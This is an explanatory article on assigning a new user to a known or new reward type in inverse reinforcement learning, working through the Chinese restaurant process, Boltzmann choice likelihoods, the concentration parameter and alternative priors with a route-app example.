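# Assigning a new user to a known or new reward type from few demonstrations

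## The problem: a new user, a few demonstrations and a set of known types

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that must merge into a congested freeway. Writing a reward function for a good merge by hand takes trial and error, because the driver has to match the speed of the traffic while keeping a safe distance from the cars around the gap. But recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already exist, and a system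 can use them to estimate how a typical driver weighs safety against speed.

Drivers differ, though, and so do the users of any system that serves many people. Suppose a system has already learned several reward functions, called reward types, that each fit a group of earlier users. A new user then provides only a few demonstrations. A demonstration is one observed piece of behaviour, either a trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) or a single choice between options. The system can assign the new user to a known type and reuse what it learned from that group, or it can create a new type if the user's wishes match no earlier user's. Engineers call the early period when a system has little or no data on a user the cold start.

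One way to decide whether a new user belongs to a known type or a new one is the Chinese restaurant process, a formula from Bayesian statistics. Each known type starts with a weight proportional to its number of earlier users, and an unseen type gets a small weight. The new user's demonstrations then raise or lower each weight according to how well that type explains them.

### From choices to rewards

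In this invented example, a navigation app offers each user a fast route and a quiet route. Each demonstration is one choice between the two. Of the app's 100 earlier users, 85 are of type A and choose the quiet route 20% of the time, and 15 are of type B and choose it 80% of the time.

These percentages describe behaviour. Turning them into rewards takes a model of how a preference produces choices, and the model has to leave room for inconsistency: if people always took the route they valued more, nobody could belong to type A, whose members take both. The usual answer is the Boltzmann choice model, which makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

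P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a; r)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; r))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward function, and the sum runs over every available action b. Q(s, a; r) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks higher-value actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action gets nearly all of the probability. The probability of all the actions in a trajectory is the product of these probabilities, one for each step. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses this likelihood, which comes from earlier work by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir.

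A single choice between two routes has no later steps to plan for, so the value of a route is simply its reward. Write d for the reward of the quiet route minus the reward of the fast one. The formula then shrinks to

P(quiet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

With β = 1, type A's 20% corresponds to d = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and type B's 80% corresponds to d ≈ +1.39. Researchers who train language models on human preferences call the same expression the Bradley-Terry model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) poses nearly the same task as the route app. Its population consists of human types, each with its own reward function, and a learner must infer a new person's reward from a few preference demonstrations.

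Setting β = 1 for everyone assumes that all users follow their preferences equally reliably. Two-way choices depend only on the product βd, so they cannot distinguish a strong preference followed carelessly from a weak one followed reliably. For example, a person with type A's rewards and half its reliability would choose the quiet route a third of the time, as would a reliable user with half the reward difference. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) make this criticism of most methods that learn several rewards, including Choi and Kim's, which fixes one value of β for all users. Their own method puts the rewards on a common scale and sorts trajectories by reward and randomness at the same time. It needs sufficiently long trajectories to tell the two apart, and a new user's three choices between two routes are not enough.

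### One reward for everybody, or one for each

The simplest way to use the earlier users' choices is to pool them and fit a single reward. If every user of the app contributes the same number of choices, the quiet route's share is 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 29%, and the fitted difference is d ≈ −0.90. No user has this reward, which understates type A's preference for the fast route and has the wrong sign for type B.

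Whether that matters depends on how the app uses it. An app that recommends the higher-reward route would always recommend the fast one, which suits 85 users and fails 15. The damage from pooling falls mostly on the smaller group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that averaging suppresses minority views in this way, and that the harm compounds for someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. When the groups are similar in size, pooling serves neither well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

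Pooling also discards the record of who made which choice, and the types are visible only in that record. If each user of the app had made one choice, 29% of the choices would be quiet, exactly as they would be if all 100 people were alike and each chose the quiet route 29% of the time. With two choices per person, the two populations can be distinguished, because 13.0% of people in the mixed population would choose the quiet route both times, against 8.4% in the uniform one. Real datasets often have only a few choices per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three votes each.

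Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids the averaging but leaves too little data for each fit. After three choices, the observed share of quiet choices can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A share of 0 or 1 pushes the best-fitting d to minus or plus infinity, and this would happen for 52% of type A newcomers. About 10% of type A newcomers would choose the quiet route at least twice by chance, and an app that judged them only on their own choices would conclude that they prefer quiet routes.

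Longer tasks are also harder because many reward functions explain the same few trajectories. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere explains them, since it makes every behaviour optimal. The Boltzmann model makes this explanation less likely, because it assumes that people with zero reward choose at random, which makes consistent choices improbable. However, it does not help with the parts of the task that the demonstrations never reached.

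One could still learn a reward for each person first and group the results afterwards. Choi and Kim expected this to fail because the individual estimates would be too poor to group. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this idea in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They simulated 30 users, each of whom labelled 50 short clips of robot movement as good or bad, and compared ways of sorting the users into groups. Training a separate model for each user and then grouping by the models' scores gave a silhouette score of 0.12 with five groups. The silhouette score measures how cleanly groups separate, and its maximum is 1. Learning the groups and their rewards together gave 0.54.

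In a companion experiment with 50 or 100 labels per user, Kim and colleagues trained one robot policy for each group. With three or five groups and noise-free labels, these policies served both the average user and the worst-off 30% better than either a single pooled policy or one policy per user. All of this evidence comes from scripted users whose preferences were weightings of three features of movement. It shows that sharing data within groups can work, but not how neatly real people fall into groups. A newcomer usually gives far fewer than 50 labels, and training a separate policy for each user should work even worse with so few.

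### How the idea of an open-ended set of types arose

Grouping raises the question of how many groups to allow. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Wilson, Fern and colleagues, 2007) addressed this question for a learner that faces a sequence of tasks. It modelled the tasks as draws from an infinite mixture, in which each task belongs to a class and the number of classes has no upper limit. The learner used what it had learned from earlier tasks as its starting assumption for the next one, and it could assign a task unlike all earlier ones to a new class. The paper reported much faster learning after only a small number of tasks. This was ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner had to infer what kind of environment it was in, but not what another person wanted.

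Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* why leaving the number of classes open is worth the trouble. Learning several tasks together helps when they are related but can hurt when they are not, an effect known as negative transfer. A fixed number of classes that is too small forces some unrelated tasks together.

Two 2011 papers extended inverse reinforcement learning to several reward functions. Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf estimated a separate reward for each trajectory and linked the estimates through a common prior, without grouping the trajectories. Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues alternated between assigning trajectories to groups and refitting each group's reward, but the analyst had to choose the number of groups beforehand. They assumed that a new trajectory came from the same population as the old ones and estimated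 its reward as a weighted average of the groups' rewards.

Choi and Kim's 2012 paper applied the infinite mixture to reward functions, which made it possible to group them without fixing the number of groups in advance. It also dropped the assumption that a new user belongs to a known type, so a new trajectory can come from a reward function that no earlier trajectory had.

### The mixture and its four ingredients

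The underlying model is a Dirichlet process mixture, which *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) writes as G ∼ DP(α, G0), θ ∼ G, x ∼ F(θ). For this problem, θ is a person's reward function, x is the person's behaviour and F is the Boltzmann choice model. G is the unknown distribution of reward functions across the population, and the Dirichlet process (DP) is a probability distribution over such distributions. Any G it produces puts its weight on separate points, so two people can have exactly the same reward function and therefore share a type. There are infinitely many potential types, but any finite set of users occupies only finitely many of them.

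To place a newcomer, a system needs four things from the model.

The **base distribution**, G0, is the prior over reward functions for a type that nobody has seen yet:

r_new ∼ G0

Choi and Kim's prior gives each entry of the reward function an independent normal distribution. For the route app, we assume that a new type's chance of choosing the quiet route is uniform between 0 and 1. With β = 1, this gives d a standard logistic distribution, because d falls below some value x exactly when the chance of choosing quiet falls below 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Since that chance is uniform, the probability of this is also 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the logistic distribution function. Half of the prior lies between d = −1.10 and d = 1.10, and types A and B are at its 20th and 80th percentiles.

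The **type count**, n_k, is the number of earlier users in type k. With N earlier users in all, it gives each known type its prior weight:

P(type k) = n_k / (N + α)

The **concentration parameter**, α, sets the prior weight of a new type:

P(new type) = α / (N + α)

In the example α = 1, so the new type carries as much prior weight as one earlier user.

The **likelihood** is the probability of the newcomer's demonstrations D, with actions a_i in situations s_i, under a given reward function:

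P(D | r) = Π_i P(a_i | s_i, r)

Choi and Kim count trajectories, because their data don't record who produced each one. An app with user accounts has that record, so it can group each person's demonstrations and count people instead. If it counted trajectories, a type with a few very active members would look like a popular one.

### Bayes' rule over the known types and one new type

With K known types, the newcomer falls under one of K + 1 hypotheses. By Bayes' rule the posterior weight of each, meaning its probability after the demonstrations, is proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood:

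w_k ∝ n_k / (N + α) × P(D | r_k), for each known type k

w_new ∝ α / (N + α) × ∫ P(D | r) G0(r) dr

Dividing each of the K + 1 results by their sum turns them into probabilities. The integral is the marginal likelihood. A new type has no reward function yet, so the formula averages the likelihood over every reward that the base distribution allows. N + α appears in every line, so it cancels, and for the route app the three hypotheses start at 85 to 15 to 1. Each choice the newcomer makes then multiplies each hypothesis's number by the probability of that choice under that hypothesis, given the earlier choices.

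Other, simpler methods make the same decision. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, consider an interactive museum display that must adjust to each visitor before the visitor walks away. Their method updates a belief over known types by Bayes' rule, as above, but its list of types is fixed, so a visitor unlike any earlier one still gets a policy from the library. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for new types. It converts behaviour into points in space, assigns a new point to the nearest known cluster, and marks it as a candidate for a new cluster if it lies too far from all of them. The cut-off is 0.1 on two of its simulated robot tasks and 0.05 on a third, and the number of earlier members in a cluster does not affect the assignment. The Bayesian rule replaces the cut-off with a comparison of probabilities,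 but somebody still has to use judgement to choose α and G0.

The formula also assumes that a person has the same reward function throughout and that the known rewards r_k are exact. Choi and Kim assume a single reward function only within a trajectory, and they point out that the same person's reward may change with the situation. In practice, the system has to estimate the known rewards. If type B's 15 members made three choices each, its 80% rate is estimated from 45 choices and has a standard error of about six percentage points, even if the system grouped everyone correctly. Choi and Kim account for this uncertainty by averaging over many plausible groupings of the earlier data, each with its own estimated rewards. The route example uses rates of exactly 20% and 80% to keep the arithmetic short.

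## Setting the prior weights of known types and a new one

The route app's starting weights of 85, 15 and 1 come from taking a model with a fixed number of possible types and letting that number go to infinity.

### From a fixed list of types to an open one

Suppose that the population contains L possible types and that type k has an unknown share p_k of it. Choi and Kim give the shares a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over lists of proportions that add up to one, and then draw each observation's type c_m from those shares:

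p ∼ Dirichlet(α/L, …, α/L)

c_m ∼ p

The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution act like imaginary earlier users. Each type starts with α/L of a user, which makes α imaginary users in total, and every real user adds one to the count of their type. The probability that the next user has type k is the type's share of all these users, real and imaginary:

P(type k) = (n_k + α/L) / (N + α)

As L grows, the imaginary part α/L shrinks to nothing, and a type with n_k members keeps n_k/(N + α). The probability of each empty type also shrinks to nothing, but there are more and more empty types. If K types have members, the other L − K together have

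(L − K)/L × α/(N + α)

which approaches α/(N + α), the prior weight of a new type.

For the app, α = 1. If only two types were possible, type A would get 85.5/101 = 84.7% and type B 15.3%, leaving no probability for a new type. With ten possible types, the eight that have no users yet share 0.8%. As the number of possible types goes to infinity, type A gets 85/101 = 84.2%, type B gets 14.9% and a new type gets 1.0%.

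Dividing α by L is essential. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula for the same kind of prediction, gives every possible type one imaginary user, however many types there are. With 1,000 possible types, type A would get 86/1,100 = 7.8% under this rule despite having 85 of the 100 users, and adding more types would reduce it further.

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) traces the open-ended rule to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 added one extra place to Laplace's rule for outcomes that nobody had seen yet. De Morgan did not justify the change, but Zabell does, using the work of J. F. C. Kingman, who took the limit above in the 1970s. Zabell also describes an urn that produces the same probabilities. For the app, the urn holds 85 balls in type A's colour, 15 in type B's and one black ball. Each user's arrival is a random draw. A coloured ball goes back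 with another of the same colour, and the black ball goes back with a ball of a new colour. Changing α changes the weight of the black ball.

The name "Chinese restaurant process" comes from another version of the same procedure, in which customers enter a restaurant one at a time. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or sits at an empty one.

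### What the rule assumes about the next user

The rule treats users as exchangeable, which means that the order in which they arrived makes no difference. Take three users, two of whom share a type, with α = 1. If the two who match arrive first, the probabilities are 1 for the first user, 1/2 for the second joining them and 1/3 for the third starting a new type, which multiply to 1/6. If the odd one out arrives second, they are 1, 1/2 and 1/3 again. For N users in K types, multiplying the rule over all arrivals gives

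P(grouping) = α^K × Π_k (n_k − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + N − 1)]

and the only facts about the users in this expression are the sizes of the groups.

That is a strong assumption about newcomers. If the 15 type B users were the 15 most recent arrivals, most people would suspect that the app had started to attract a different crowd and would expect the next user to be type B. The rule would still give type B a prior weight of 14.9%. Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010) point out more generally in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* that order matters in much real data, such as news stories.

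The rule treats the new user and the earlier users as draws from one population, so a "new" type is one that this population already contained but that no earlier user had. Choi and Kim present their model as relaxing the assumption that a new trajectory comes from the same population as the old ones, but it does so only in this limited sense. The app's 1.0% therefore doesn't cover a change in the population, such as a launch in a city with different streets.

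The rule also has no place for a user whose type is unique. Zabell explains that in Kingman's general theory, a type that appears once will either never appear again or recur infinitely often as the sample grows. The Dirichlet process assumes that every type has a positive share of the population, so every type eventually recurs. What the app learns about a new type will then be useful for a later user, but the assumption isn't based on evidence about people.

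### The prior when the grouping is uncertain

The weights become a prior over rewards once each known type contributes its reward function. For M earlier trajectories, Choi and Kim write the prior for a new trajectory's reward r as

P(r) = α/(α + M) × P(r | μ, σ) + 1/(α + M) × Σ_k n_k δ(r − r_k)

P(r | μ, σ) is the base distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ for each entry of the reward. The term δ(r − r_k) puts all its probability on the reward r_k. The prior combines one such term for each known type, weighted by its count, with some probability spread thinly over all other rewards.

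This formula takes the grouping of the earlier data as given. Choi and Kim allow for other groupings by drawing S samples, each a complete grouping with its own rewards, and averaging over them. The second term then becomes

1/(α + M) × Σ_s Σ_k (n_k^(s)/S) δ(r − r_k^(s))

where n_k^(s) and r_k^(s) are the count and reward of type k in sample s. Suppose the app draws four samples. Three of them contain the familiar groups of 85 and 15, and the fourth splits the larger group into 60 and 25. The group of 25 then enters the prior with a count of 25/4 = 6.25, or 6.2% of the total weight. Since the counts attach to rewards and not to labels, nobody has to decide whether this group "is" type A. The new type has weight 1/101 in every sample, because α/(α + M) does not involve the grouping at all.

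Fractional counts account for the uncertainty with less computation. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) replaces n_k with the sum of the probabilities that each earlier demonstration belongs to type k. An earlier user who is 70% likely to be type B and 30% likely to be type A adds 0.7 to B's count and 0.3 to A's. This accounts for uncertainty about which type each user belongs to, but it keeps a single list of types with a single reward for each. Choi and Kim's average also accounts for uncertainty about the list itself.

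### Choosing α

It is hard to have an opinion about α directly, but most people could guess how many types there are among 100 users. Each arrival starts a new type with probability α/(i − 1 + α), where i is the user's place in the order of arrival, so the expected number of types is the sum

E[K] = Σ_i α/(i − 1 + α), for i from 1 to N

which is roughly α ln(1 + N/α), as *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* notes. For 100 users the approximation gives 4.6 types at α = 1 and 15.2 at α = 5. The exact sums are slightly higher:

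| α | Expected types among 100 users | Prior weight of a new type for user 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 15.7 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 24.4 | 9.1% |

An engineer who expects about five kinds of user would choose α = 1. With this α, the prior weight of a new type falls from 9.1% for the eleventh user to 1.0% for the 101st and 0.1% for the 1,001st.

The earlier users can also help to set α. In the formula for the probability of a grouping, α appears only in α^K and in the denominator, and the probability is highest when α makes the expected number of types equal the observed number. The app found two types among 100 users, which suggests α ≈ 0.2. With α = 1, the probability of finding two types or fewer would have been only about 6%.

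The best-fitting value of α, 0.2, depends heavily on one small number, the count of two. A more cautious approach gives α its own prior and updates it along with everything else. With an exponential prior whose mean is 1, the app's grouping lowers the average value of α from 1 to about 0.36, still above the best-fitting value. The running example keeps α = 1, which gives a new type about five times as much prior weight as the best-fitting value would.

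*Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, which has a different application, instead raises α on a schedule. A small α at the beginning keeps the method from splitting sparse data into too many groups, and a larger one later allows finer distinctions. However, changing α makes the order of arrival matter. In the example of three users, the two arrival orders have equal probability only if α is the same for the second and third arrivals.

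The effect of this choice in inverse reinforcement learning is less clear. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's approach and varied α. Their data were 20 simulated trajectories of 20 steps each on a grid of coloured objects. Half came from an expert who sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and half from an expert with the opposite preferences. They ran the sampler for 300 sweeps, updating every assignment and every reward in each sweep. They scored the resulting grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one.

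| α | Types recovered (true number: 2) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

The prior expectation for 20 trajectories rises from 3.6 types at α = 1 to 11.3 at α = 10, yet the number of types recovered rose only from three to four. The trajectories evidently outweighed most of the prior. But the best α can't be determined from the table, because the results come from a single random seed and the sampler had not settled. In their main experiment, Katupilla and Lakshminath used α = 5 with 500 sweeps and recovered the two types perfectly, so at that value the length of the run mattered more than changing α did in the table. When they added a third expert, whose behaviour overlapped with the others', no α between 5 and 15 raised the index above 0.58.

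Their paper concludes that α needs tuning to the size of the problem, and it lists a prior over α as future work. The prior has more influence for a newcomer than it had in this test, because three choices between two routes contain far less evidence than 20 steps on a grid. The app's starting value of 1.0% will therefore affect its result.

### Counting people or counting trajectories

So far, N and n_k have counted people. Choi and Kim, Rajasekaran and colleagues, and Katupilla and Lakshminath count trajectories instead. In most of their experiments this makes no difference, because each simulated expert contributes the same number of trajectories, but real users contribute different numbers.

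Suppose that the app's 85 type A users have recorded two trips each and its 15 type B users, who commute on foot every day, have recorded ten each. Counting trips gives 170 for type A and 150 for type B, so the prior weights become 53.0% for type A, 46.7% for type B and 0.3% for a new type. Compared with counting users, this triples type B's weight because its 15 users record so many trips, and it cuts the new type's weight by more than two thirds because there are more trips than users.

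The right count depends on whether the app is assigning a type to a trip or to a person. For the next anonymous trip, 46.7% is a sensible prior for type B, because frequent walkers produce nearly half of the trips. For a new user, the relevant share is 15%, because 15 of 100 earlier users were type B. Exchangeability also supports counting people, because ten trips by one walker resemble one another much more than ten trips by ten strangers. Treating one walker's trips as ten separate draws from the population overstates what the app knows about that population.

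In Choi and Kim's test on the video game Mario Bros., four players with different styles contributed three trajectories each, and the method sorted the 12 trajectories into five types. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert player's and split the enemy killer's three between two types. An algorithm that groups people would have kept each player's trajectories together, because it multiplies the likelihoods of all of a person's trajectories before it compares types. Counting people instead of trajectories also changes the prior for the next player. With α = 1, a new type gets 1/13 = 7.7% after 12 trajectories but 1/5 = 20% after four people.

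Counting people forces one reward function on each person. Someone who wants the fast route on weekday mornings and the quiet one on Sundays would fit neither type. The app could instead count each combination of person and occasion, though this would allow some of the double counting.

Changing the unit also changes the meaning of α. For the 320 trips, α = 1 implies 6.3 expected types instead of 5.2, and the difference would grow with more trips per person. An α chosen for people therefore doesn't carry over to trajectories.

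### Other rules on the same counts

The Chinese restaurant process gives a new type the same 1.0% whether the first 100 users fell into two types or thirty, though most people would expect a new type to be more likely in the second case. This insensitivity is a defining property of the rule. The logician W. E. Johnson proposed what statisticians now call a sufficientness postulate, a statement of which facts about past cases are enough to predict the next one. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) summarises the results for open-ended types. If the new-type probability may depend only on N, and each known type's probability only on N and n_k, then the Dirichlet process is the only possible exchangeable model. Letting the variety among earlier users affect the prediction requires another rule.

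Zabell's objection to Johnson's postulate is that the pattern of the other counts can be informative. He considers a die with one favoured face and five others that are equally likely. In 100 throws, face 1 comes up 20 times. If every other face came up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favoured one, and its probability is about 0.2. If another face came up 40 times, face 1 is probably an ordinary face, and the best estimate of its probability is 0.12. A rule that uses only the count for face 1 and the total gives the same estimate in both cases.

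Several alternative rules use other facts about the counts. The table shows them applied to the app's 100 users, with α = 1 for rules that have that parameter.

| Rule | Type A | Type B | New type | New-type weight depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant process | 84.2% | 14.9% | 1.0% | number of users |
| Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5 | 83.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% | number of users, number of types |
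| Powered Dirichlet, exponent 0.5 | 65.4% | 27.5% | 7.1% | size of every type |
| Uniform process | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | number of types |
| Good–Turing | 85% | 15% | 0% | number of users, number of types with one user |

The Pitman–Yor process, named after Jim Pitman and Marc Yor, removes a discount d, between 0 and 1, from the count of every known type and gives the total to the new type:

P(type k) = (n_k − d)/(N + α), P(new type) = (α + dK)/(N + α)

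With two types and d = 0.5, the new type's weight only doubles, to 2.0%. With 30 types among the same 100 users, it would be 16/101 = 15.8%. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* credits Zabell (1997) with proving that this model is the only exchangeable one in which the new-type probability depends on N and K while each known type's probability depends on N and n_k. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (2015) argues that the new-type probability should depend at least on the number of types, because it summarises how varied the sample is.

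The Pitman–Yor process belongs to a wider family, the Gibbs-type priors, in which the probability of a known type may also depend on K. The review *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough* (2026) notes that explicit prediction rules are hard to obtain for the family in general. An app that has to answer quickly needs one.

The discount adds a parameter to set and implies many types. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the expected number of types among 100 users is about 21, compared with 5.2 for the Chinese restaurant process. The discount also does little to balance the known types, and type B's share in the app barely changes. *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions* (2021) criticizes the discount for shifting every count by the same amount, which lets popular types keep nearly all of their advantage.

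The powered process raises each count to a chosen exponent before comparing them. With an exponent of 0.5, the app compares √85 ≈ 9.2, √15 ≈ 3.9 and 1, which nearly doubles type B's weight. An exponent of 1 gives back the Chinese restaurant process, and an exponent of 0 gives the uniform process, in which every known type has the same weight:

P(type k) = 1/(K + α), P(new type) = α/(K + α)

Wallach and colleagues studied the uniform process, which other researchers had first used to group DNA patterns. It removes the advantage that types with more users get from their counts, but it is not exchangeable. In the earlier example of three users, two of whom share a type, the uniform process with α = 1 gives the grouping a probability of 1/4 if the matching pair arrives first and 1/6 if the odd one out arrives second. Any exponent other than 1 in the powered process also makes the probability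 depend on arrival order. With either process, the app's conclusions about its earlier users would depend on the order in which they signed up.

Wallach and colleagues tested how much the order matters in practice by grouping the abstracts of 1,000 patents on carbon nanotechnology and trying 5,000 orderings. Reordering the abstracts changed the probability of a grouping much less than moving from one plausible grouping to another. The uniform process also assigned 200 further abstracts a higher probability than the Dirichlet process did at every value of α they tried, and it found more groups. This is decent evidence for using the uniform process to group documents by topic, where nobody has reason to expect a few huge topics. The evidence applies less well to the app, because an abstract contains dozens of words that can correct a bad prior, while a newcomer makes only three choices. A prior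 of one third for a new type is also hard to defend after 100 users in a row have fitted two types.

The Good–Turing estimate makes no assumption about how the population's shares are distributed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Let m_r be the number of types with exactly r members. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) gives the estimated probability that the next observation belongs to some type with r members as

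(r + 1) m_{r+1} / N

Setting r = 0 gives a new type a prior weight of m_1/N, the proportion of users who are alone in their type. The idea is that each of these users recently introduced a new type, so their proportion indicates how often new types still appear.

In the app no type has exactly one member, so the estimate for a new type is zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so without a minimum weight for the new type the app could never recognise one, however strange the newcomer's choices were. The formula also fails for the known types. For types with 85 members it gives 86 × m_86/100 = 0, because no type has 86. The 85% and 15% in the table come from a simple repair, which divides the weight left after the new type's share in proportion to the counts. Good–Turing works well with many types of many sizes, like the species in a forest, but two types are too few for it.

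With many types, Good–Turing and Pitman–Yor give similar new-type probabilities. Wallach and colleagues' large-sample formulas for the Pitman–Yor process imply that a proportion d of the types has exactly one member, so m_1 ≈ dK. When N is large, the process's new-type probability is about dK/N, and therefore about m_1/N, the Good–Turing estimate. *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model* (Cerquetti, 2019) proves a stronger result: if the population really follows a Pitman–Yor distribution, the two approaches correspond exactly at any sample size. The large-sample formulas also suggest setting d to the proportion of known types with a single member. For the app that proportion is zero, which reduces Pitman–Yor to the Chinese restaurant process.

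The best reason not to weight the known types by their user counts would be knowledge of how the earlier users arrived. If the 85 type A users signed up because one employer installed the app on its staff's phones, their number reflects that employer's decision and is weak evidence of the next downloader's type. Equal weights for the known types would then be a better starting point than 85 to 15, with α still small enough that a new type starts with less weight than any known type.

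## Scoring the demonstrations under each known type

The prior weights of 85, 15 and 1 describe the population before the newcomer has done anything. The likelihood of the newcomer's demonstrations under each type then updates these weights. This likelihood is easier to calculate for a known type because the system already has that type's reward function.

### From a reward function to the probability of a trajectory

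For one choice between two routes, the likelihood is simply 20% or 80%. A trajectory takes more work, because people choose many actions for what they lead to. The system has to solve a planning problem for each type to find out what every action is worth to its members. Choi and Kim define these values with two equations:

Q*(s, a; r) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a; r)

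T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. V*(s) is the value of being in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Each equation depends on the other's result, so an algorithm starts with a guess and applies both repeatedly until the values settle. It then puts the Q-values into the Boltzmann formula and multiplies together the resulting probabilities of the person's actions.

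Suppose a walker can stay on the main road, for a reward of 0, or turn off towards the river, for a reward of −0.5. At the river, the walker chooses between a quiet path with reward d and a street back to the main road with reward 0. Assume β = 1 and no discounting. For type A, d = −1.39, so the best plan at the river is the street and turning off is worth −0.5 in total. A type A walker turns off 38% of the time. For type B, d = 1.39, so the best plan is the path and turning off is worth 0.89 in total. A type B walker turns off 71% of the time. The probability of turning off and then taking the path is 7.6% under type A and 56.6% under type B. The choice of the path alone favours type B by a factor of 4. Including the turn raises this factor to 7.5, although the turn's immediate reward is the same for both types.

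Katupilla and Lakshminath, as well as Zhu and colleagues, use a "soft" version of the planning step, which replaces the maximum with (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a; r)). It gives a factor of 7.0 for the same walk. The difference comes from label bias, a flaw in Choi and Kim's likelihood that Arora, Banerjee and Doshi criticise in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020). Label bias makes a trajectory's probability depend on the number of junctions along the way as well as on the reward. If three routes are equally good, but one branches off at the first junction and the other two separate only at the second, the step-by-step formula gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Arora and colleagues prefer a model in which the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward, so each route gets 1/3. Soft planning gives the same probabilities when the outcome of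 every action is certain. Much of the bias cancels when a system compares types, because the junctions are the same for every type, but the walk to the river shows that some of it can remain.

Chance events such as a closed gate also affect a trajectory's probability. They are equally probable under every type, so they cancel when the types are compared, but the planner must still model them.

The system has to plan only once for each known type. It can then store the action probabilities and look them up when a newcomer's demonstrations arrive. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler has to plan again for every new reward it tries, which takes up most of its running time.

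### Scoring a person's demonstrations together

Multiplying many probabilities soon produces numbers that a computer can't represent. With four equally likely actions at each step, the product rounds to zero after 538 steps in the standard double-precision format, and Zhu and colleagues simulated trajectories of up to 2,000 steps. If every type's likelihood rounds to zero, the system has nothing to compare. Programs therefore add logarithms:

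log w_k = log n_k + Σ_i log P(a_i | s_i, r_k) + constant

Suppose the newcomer to the route app chooses the quiet route three times. Type A scores ln 85 + 3 ln 0.2 = −0.39, type B scores ln 15 + 3 ln 0.8 = 2.04, and the new type scores −1.39. The app converts these scores to probabilities by subtracting the largest from all three, exponentiating the results and dividing each by their sum.

| Quiet choices in a row | Type A | Type B | New type |
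|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.2% | 14.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 72.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 89.2% | 2.9% |

For each type, the sum has to include everything the newcomer has done. If the app scored each of the three choices separately, type A would lead 58% to 41% each time, and a majority vote would put the newcomer in type A. Scoring the choices jointly gives type B 89%, because a type A user rarely makes the less likely choice three times in a row. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), which deals with cold starts in learning users' preferences, also multiplies the probabilities of a user's choices. A system can instead update after every answer, as *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) does for a fixed number of user types. The result for the known types is the same, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

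Joint scoring, combined with the prior weights, also correctly assigns most of the 10% of type A newcomers who choose the quiet route at least twice in three trips. One fast choice exactly cancels one quiet choice in the comparison of A with B, so two quiet choices and one fast one leave type A ahead by 58% to 41%, the same as after a single quiet choice. Only the 0.8% of type A newcomers who choose the quiet route all three times are assigned to type B.

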